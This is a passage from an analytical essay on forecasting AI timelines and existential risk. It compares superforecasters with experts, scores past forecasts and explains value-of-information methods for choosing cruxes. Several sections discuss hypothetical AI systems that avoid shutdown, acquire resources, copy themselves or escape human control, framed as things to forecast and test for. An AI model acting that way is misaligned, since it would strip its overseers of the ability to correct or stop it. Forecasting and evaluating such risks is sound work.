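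The way tournaments pick winners could even make this worse. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of an event that upsets most forecasts. One forecaster correctly says 5 percent every year and another says 1 percent. In any year without the event, the second gets the better Brier score. Over a four-year tournament there is an 81 percent chance that the event never happens and that the overconfident forecaster wins. (The numbers are invented, and real tournaments reduce the problem by asking many different questions, but a rare upheaval would affect many of them at once.)

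Experts may also know things that are hard to pick up from reading the news. Most educated people roughly understand how elections and wars work, but in 2022 few understood even roughly how AI systems were improving. Some superforecasters in the tournament thought the recent advances were mostly hype, and one sceptic in the collaboration admitted to working "completely outside of my area of expertise" on the cost of computing. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI then progressed faster than either group had forecast, and that the superforecasters were further off.

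However, the tournament's "experts" included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. One participant complained that they had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Correctly predicting how fast AI improves also would not show that someone is right about whether it will kill people.

Some skilled forecasters are also concerned about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that several of their concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an outstanding record, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. That is only one group, and the reader acknowledged noticing it partly because its view matched their own.

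### Borrowing from both

The simplest compromise is to average the two groups' forecasts, but the result depends on the type of average, as it did with Freitas-Groff's reference classes. The arithmetic mean of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent.

If the forecaster thinks one default or the other is right but doesn't know which, she should use the arithmetic mean and weight it by her confidence in each. Suppose she gives the concerned group only a 10 percent chance of being right:

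0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is nearly 18 times the sceptics' own figure. Someone who mostly sides with the superforecasters should usually give an estimate well above theirs, unless she is almost certain that the concerned group is wrong. The same arithmetic would give influence to any group that makes an alarming claim, so the 10 percent needs a justification. In this case, the concerned group has some relevant knowledge and the sceptics accept several of its premises, which is not true of most groups that predict doom.

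Trusting each group on different parts of the problem would be better still. Superforecasters have earned trust on how governments will behave over the next year or two, while people who follow AI closely deserve more trust on what the next systems will be able to do. Neither group has a track record of forecasting what happens after AI surpasses people, which is where they disagree most.

The disagreement makes less difference to some decisions than one would expect from the forecasts. When the tournament's organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy response was the same for a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most people dying.

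### The dispute in 2026

Superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI to come later than experts do. FRI now surveys both groups regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

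The median in both groups was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so each group's even-odds date is later. The experts gave roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80 percent. On the same assumption, they gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, or roughly 60 percent overall, so their even-odds date would fall between 2050 and 2065.

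Superforecasters also expected faster progress in software than the AI experts did. They predicted that by 2028 an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the AI experts predicted this would happen by 2030.

The panel also rated how much AI will have mattered by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered in mid-2025 and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave AI an 8.5 percent chance of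 reaching level 10, close to the experts' 11 percent.

These results show agreement about when AI will arrive and how important it will be, but not whether the two groups have come closer on extinction. A technology can matter as much as farming without causing extinction. In fact, 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58 percent of the experts. The panel's experts are also a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023, so some of the apparent convergence comes from comparing different people.

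In November 2026 several forecasters who follow AI closely moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone who worked on the update now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, the member with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company.

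The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *“I was seriously wrong”*. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he instead expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

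The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In the November 27 debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI research would become self-reinforcing and produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Still, Erdil took the cautious side in that debate, with a median for full automation a decade earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI, which sounds like an easier target. The LEAP panel had answered six months before, so newer evidence may explain part of the difference. Selection may explain another part, because people who spend their days forecasting AI tend to think it very important. But Sentinel and Patel changed their minds, and new evidence explains a recent change more easily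 than a long-standing enthusiasm for AI does.

Earlier dates for advanced AI weaken some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. In 2023 one sceptic said that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, because it would take a long time to build such an AI, for it to go wrong and for it to kill everyone. If AI that surpasses every expert arrives around 2030, that leaves about 70 years before 2100 for the rest to happen, so a sceptic who relied on that argument should move some of the harm expected after 2100 into this century. A sceptic who doubts that AI would ever have a reason to kill everyone needs to change their forecast much less. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent.

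## Checking the methods against forecasts that have resolved

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened.

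### The tournament's first results

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that happened. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
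|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The ratios, calculated for this report, are likelihood ratios for trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI progress. Their product is about 65, so someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 98 percent of the weight. But the four outcomes share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If they are counted as a single observation, the ratio is only about 3 and the experts get 75 percent of the weight.

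On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, the experts more so than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology advances quickly and less accurate when it stalls.

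The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these formulas.

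Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. Over three years, even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that they beat a forecast of "no change".

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LEAP, the panel that now surveys both groups, has repeated the error about AI over shorter periods. One question asked how long a software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, an AI could complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos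 model, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports as 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the improvement that forecasters expected by December had already happened.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published some of his own wrong forecasts. He predicted that the best AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted lower scores, but the best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

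Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far there hasn't been one. A forecaster who reacted to the benchmark results by making every AI forecast more dramatic would have overestimated these effects.

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI researchers and other experts did somewhat better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd thought that when they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

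The company leaders' forecasts would look worse under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, mostly by such leaders. By September, it had been able to settle five, and only one was correct. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as a small error. A more serious reason for caution about these leaders' forecasts is that they benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so they might have made similar predictions even if progress had been slow.

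The best forecasts of benchmark scores came from people who follow AI closely. About a year ahead, 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* sets some of their median forecasts against the results:

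| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, which most of the LEAP panel later misjudged, so public information was enough to foresee the speed of progress on that benchmark. But even they expected only about half the actual revenue, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

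### Mathematics

Forecasters' largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach certain milestones. Their median answer for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000. Assuming an even chance by 2054 and the same chance every year, the probability of a solution within two years was about 4 percent.

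LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters a similar question in August and September 2025. The median forecast in both groups was about a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He had almost no base rate to work from. The seven problems had been open for about a hundred years on average, and one had been solved. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, which would give about a 4 percent chance that any of the remaining six is solved in the next five years.

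Mayland went ten times higher, to 40 percent by 2030. The biggest reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether to take Hassabis seriously or assume he was exaggerating. He then did a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

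Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, arguing that there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. This causal argument was an inside view that sounded sensible but failed. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that, as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

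In September an OpenAI model solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that the equations can break down, giving results that no real fluid could produce. The proof depends on an extra force that most experts leave out of the equations. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* therefore says the model solved the problem as written, but perhaps not as many mathematicians imagine it.

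On November 20 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

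Some of the cautious forecasts may still earn good scores. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after a journal or similar outlet has published it, two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so it can't recognise any of these proofs before late 2028. Mayland knew about this rule and gave only 2 percent for 2027, which will probably count as an excellent forecast. If the 5 percent forecast for 2026 used the same rule, it was too high. Such numbers may mostly be estimates of how soon the institute will recognise a proof, so anyone who reads them as estimates of what AI can do will be misled.

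### A forecast based on computing power

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an AGI forecast that used neither a base rate nor a panel. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then estimated how fast available computation was growing and worked out when it would be enough. Her central date was in the 2050s.

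In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says he thinks the structure of this "biological anchors" model has held up remarkably well. AI has improved mainly through more computation, and Cotra came close to predicting how much companies would spend on it. The large error was in one input. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent a year.

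Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by its efficiency, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times (10¹²) the effective compute of 2020, and growth is constant. The number of years this takes is

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12

The first gives 2042 and the second 2032. When John Crox put measured growth into Davidson's later version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Many of Cotra's critics had attacked the strange comparisons with brains and evolution, but in the simplified version, a 100-fold error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the date by only two to four years.

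Cotra had based the efficiency estimate mainly on one paper, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition program took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Later research supported raising the rate instead, because matching an old program leaves much less room for improvement than advancing the best current systems. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

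Cotra's published range did not make up for the error either, because it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that are now typical. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as this one instead of ranges. Astral Codex Ten also includes a less charitable explanation from a commenter, who suspects that social pressure kept the conclusion respectable and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to preserve it. The commenter admits that this is very hard to test.

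AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote his review, so he compared Cotra's date with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. But researchers have measured efficiency, one of the inputs to her forecast. Building a forecast from parts lets observers find the faulty part years before the final date, which is impossible with a bare guess of 2053.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems have become strong forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their latest lead at 0.26 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

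De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems have probably also caught up with skilled people on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. A year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. Before that result, the company Good Judgment had criticised the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, because the human scores dated from a single exercise in 2024 and many of the questions concerned weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence because both sides answered the same questions.

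Yet AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, according to Alexander. This adds little to the evidence from human forecasters, because the AI systems learn from human writing and read the same news. But it does show that skill at forecasting other subjects doesn't automatically extend to AI progress, even in a system that can read hundreds of sources in a few minutes.

AI forecasters may also be weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. All five scenarios in the list are conditional, since they assume that AI can do all cognitive work.

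In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI development, with technical checks on data centres. This is close to scenario C, strict international limits. The forecasts were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander says his own movement has put its money and energy into such a treaty. He remained hopeful because the systems had not been proven on questions so unlike the usual ones, but he admitted it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views.

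The excuse is reasonable, but a forecaster could use it to dismiss any unwelcome forecast about something new. She can guard against this by deciding, before she sees a system's answer, which kinds of question she would trust it on.

### Bad method, bad luck or a new trend

Some experts told Alexander that the poor record on AI needs no special explanation, because questions about AI tend to go wrong together. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10 percent chance to a year of very fast progress. If that year comes, she may miss 30 benchmark questions at once and look incompetent, even though her probability was right. A person who follows a dozen unrelated fields should expect a surprise this unlikely in about one of them.

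EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions. Overall, the forecast probabilities roughly matched how often events happened, but in some important areas they were consistently too high or too low. Good average accuracy can therefore hide a large error in one field.

Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022, 2025 and the spring of 2026. If they had learned fully from each miss, the next median forecast would have been as likely to be too high as too low, and the chance of three low ones in a row would have been 1 in 8. That is suggestive but far from conclusive. Forecasts have not always been too low, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions that 352 AI researchers had made six years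 earlier and, at first look, found them about right.

Todd's explanation is that progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it produces forecasts that are too low whenever the new trend continues. The change of trend can excuse forecasts from 2022 and perhaps 2025, but it is a poor excuse for those made in spring 2026, after forecasters had seen more than a year of the faster trend.

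Forecasters also made plain errors of method. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a benchmark score rising from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one rising from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the first rise as only two points will expect the next one to be small too. Epoch AI found from forecasters' written reasons that some who underestimated scores on the cybersecurity benchmark had stressed how hard it was instead of extending the trend in scores.

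The accurate forecasts of FrontierMath suggest that better methods would have helped, at least with benchmarks. They would probably not have been enough for the Millennium problems, which had no score to extrapolate. Forecasters had to judge whether skill at hard exercises would lead to original proofs, and the only available base rate came from human mathematicians.

### From short-range scores to distant scenarios

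The people who were most accurate about the near future don't agree about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Similarly, among Epoch AI's 421 respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

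These results rule out a strong link between forecasting skill and views about risk, but not a modest one. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, much of the difference in accuracy comes from luck, which would hide a weak link. The tournament's scores also covered climate and nuclear weapons, not just AI. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent.

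Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because the answers arrive slowly and short-range proxies are hard to find. The closest thing to a direct test is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster for border changes, where specialists had no short-range advantage.

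This gives some support to AI experts, who had an advantage in short-range forecasts about AI. But the study covers at most 25 years and is limited to subjects that change slowly, whereas a world where AI can do all cognitive work may change quickly.

The scored forecasts are much more useful for judging when such a world might begin than for judging which of the five scenarios would come next. They give a forecaster good reason to choose earlier dates than superforecasters did in 2022 and to rely more on people who follow AI closely.

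The difference affects the weighted average from the last section, where a 10 percent chance that the concerned group was right produced an estimate of about 2.1 percent for an existential catastrophe. If the forecaster treats the tournament's experts as stand-ins for that group and applies the cautious likelihood ratio of 3 from the AI questions, the 10 percent becomes 25 percent and her estimate rises to about 5 percent. That adjustment is right only if being right about AI's progress makes someone equally likely to be right about its dangers. If the two are unrelated, she should stay at 2.1 percent.

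## Choosing observations that would separate the scenarios

Most short-range forecasts about AI reveal little about which of the five scenarios would come next. A forecaster can look instead for a crux, a question that will be answered soon and could change her view of a distant outcome. Scenario planners use signposts for the same purpose, but without probabilities they can't measure how informative a signpost is. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures of how informative a question is.

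### What an answer is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance. She sees a 25 percent chance that a certain crux resolves yes, which would raise her estimate to 22 percent. A no would lower it to 6 percent. These numbers are consistent because the two possible estimates average out to her present one:

0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%

The expected shift in her belief, ignoring its direction, is

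0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percentage points

The institute prefers a logarithmic measure, the value of information (VOI), because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. VOI can be calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

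Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the VOI of a crux as the amount of entropy its answer should remove on average. If *q* is the chance of a yes,

VOI = H(*p*) − *q* H(*p* after a yes) − (1 − *q*) H(*p* after a no)

In the example, the expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.4690 − 0.25 × 0.7602 − 0.75 × 0.3274, or about 0.033 bits. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.469 bits, so resolving the crux would remove, on average, about 7 percent of the maximum.

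A crux can look more useful by one measure than by the other. In the earlier example of a building boom, the forecaster also started with a 10 percent chance of scenario D (people lose control of AI) and a 25 percent chance of the boom. The boom would raise the probability of D to 16 percent, and its absence would lower it to 8 percent. The expected shift is 3 points, half as large as for the other crux, but the VOI is only about a quarter as large.

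VOI also depends on how likely the informative answer is. In the institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the sceptics considered whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. If it did, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent. But the median sceptic gave those disasters only a 0.25 percent chance, so the question had almost no VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth watching for, even though a forecaster should expect to learn little from them.

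### Measuring disagreement

A crux that is informative for one person may not bring two people closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much an answer should reduce their disagreement. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their present disagreement is

D(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*)

The VOD is this disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

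VOD = D now − [*q* × D after a yes + (1 − *q*) × D after a no]

The two people may disagree about the chance of a yes, so *q* is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example. Alice puts the risk of doom at 60 percent whether or not AGI arrives, and is 99 percent sure that it will. Bob puts the risk at 60 percent with AGI and 0.4 percent without it, but gives AGI only a 1 percent chance, so his overall estimate is 1 percent. With logarithms to base 10, their disagreement is about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it did not. Their combined chance of AGI is 50 percent, so the VOD, which is the expected drop in their disagreement, is about 0.5. A negative VOD would mean that they should expect to end up further apart.

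### The best crux in the collaboration

The 22 participants and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading models could acquire resources, avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting, and plan how to copy themselves without human help. Counting both its short and long versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for seven.

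Even so, it would close only about 5 percent of the gap. In the pair with the median VOD, "Blake" put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and "Yael" put it at 22.9 percent. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5 percent and a no would lower it to 19.4 percent, while Blake's would hardly move. The gap would grow to about 30 points after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15 percent and Yael put it at 31.5 percent, which combine to about 22 percent.

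The expected reduction in D is 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, but weighting the two gaps directly gives a reduction of only about 1 point. If Yael is right about the chance of a yes, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because Yael's present estimate is already the average of the two later ones. The expected convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely.

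### Different questions for different people

The table shows the VOI of several questions as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is the median for the group.

| What would happen by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
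| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Most sceptics would not be swayed if safety researchers changed theirs, so a question about whether that will happen would be expected to widen the gap between the groups. Such questions also give little help in deciding what to observe, because the researchers or superforecasters would need evidence of their own before changing their minds.

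Demonstrations of dangerous abilities are more useful. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real example. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But a few concerned participants said a demonstration would reassure them, because it would show that testers could catch the danger in time.

Some popular topics had no value for the median participant on either side. More than half of each group did not think a few years of 4 percent growth in the United States had much to do with AI risk, partly because the country had grown that fast in the late 1990s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks had zero value of information for "Eve", who gave it a 15 percent chance but put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent whether or not it happened.

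These rankings come from only 11 people on each side. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, the concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking turned out to be noise.

### Why one answer rarely settles a large disagreement

A confident person cannot expect to change her mind much. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and observing some event would raise it to 20 percent, she can give that event at most a 0.6 percent chance, because a higher chance would put her present estimate above 0.12 percent.

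A single question can still be decisive if two people agree on what each answer would mean. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI causes explosive growth by 2030, and at less than 1 percent if it does not. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. Learning whether it happens would therefore remove nearly all of their disagreement about extinction.

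The Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they had one they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, since they can hold their views consistently until 2030, but cases like theirs are probably rare. Most of the years before 2100 come after 2030, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what governments will do, what goals AI systems will have and how hard it is to kill everyone.

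Concerned people and sceptics may also picture different events when they imagine the same answer. Asked to imagine that an AI "resists being shut down", a concerned person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality.

The small figures apply to one question at a time. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond if several surprising things happened together, and the effects can't simply be added because the events are related.

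### Cruxes that have moved

The evidence on two of the collaboration's questions has changed a lot since 2023. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with Claude's help in November 2026, is on both the Millennium and Hilbert lists.

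The other question was whether an AI in 2030 would forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. The sceptics put the probability at 19 percent and the concerned group put it at 33 percent. AI forecasters have since caught up with the best human forecasters, as Alexander notes, but the test in the question has not yet taken place.

Neither was a strong crux. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if AI solved one of the mathematics problems and at about 24 percent if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.12 and 0.10 percent. So if these participants respond as they predicted, even a result that surprised most forecasters should barely change their views of 2100. They might reasonably respond more strongly to a solution in 2026, because they were imagining one at any time before 2030, and an earlier solution is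 stronger evidence of fast progress.

There has been less change on other questions. One was whether at least 15 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2030. At the end of 2025, only 0.6 percent named computers or technology. Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to, but the sceptics' top crux was about their estimate of extinction risk, not when AGI will arrive. The METR question has a deadline of December 31, 2030.

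### Conditional trees

Better cruxes may exist, and interviewing experts is one way to find them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Each person named events that would greatly change their estimate and that they considered at least 10 percent likely. The next event could depend on the first, which produced a tree of possible futures with probabilities on its branches.

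The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how each answer would affect their view of the risk. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

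One of the best questions was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year. It was worth 3.6 percent of the maximum, while the best of the popular questions was worth 0.28 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, because their users choose questions that interest them in their own right. The figure of nine is also very uncertain, because there were only eight forecasters.

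*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster can also borrow the structure of someone else's tree and fill in her own probabilities, which is easier than building a model from scratch. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with questions about the risk of near-extinction given each answer.

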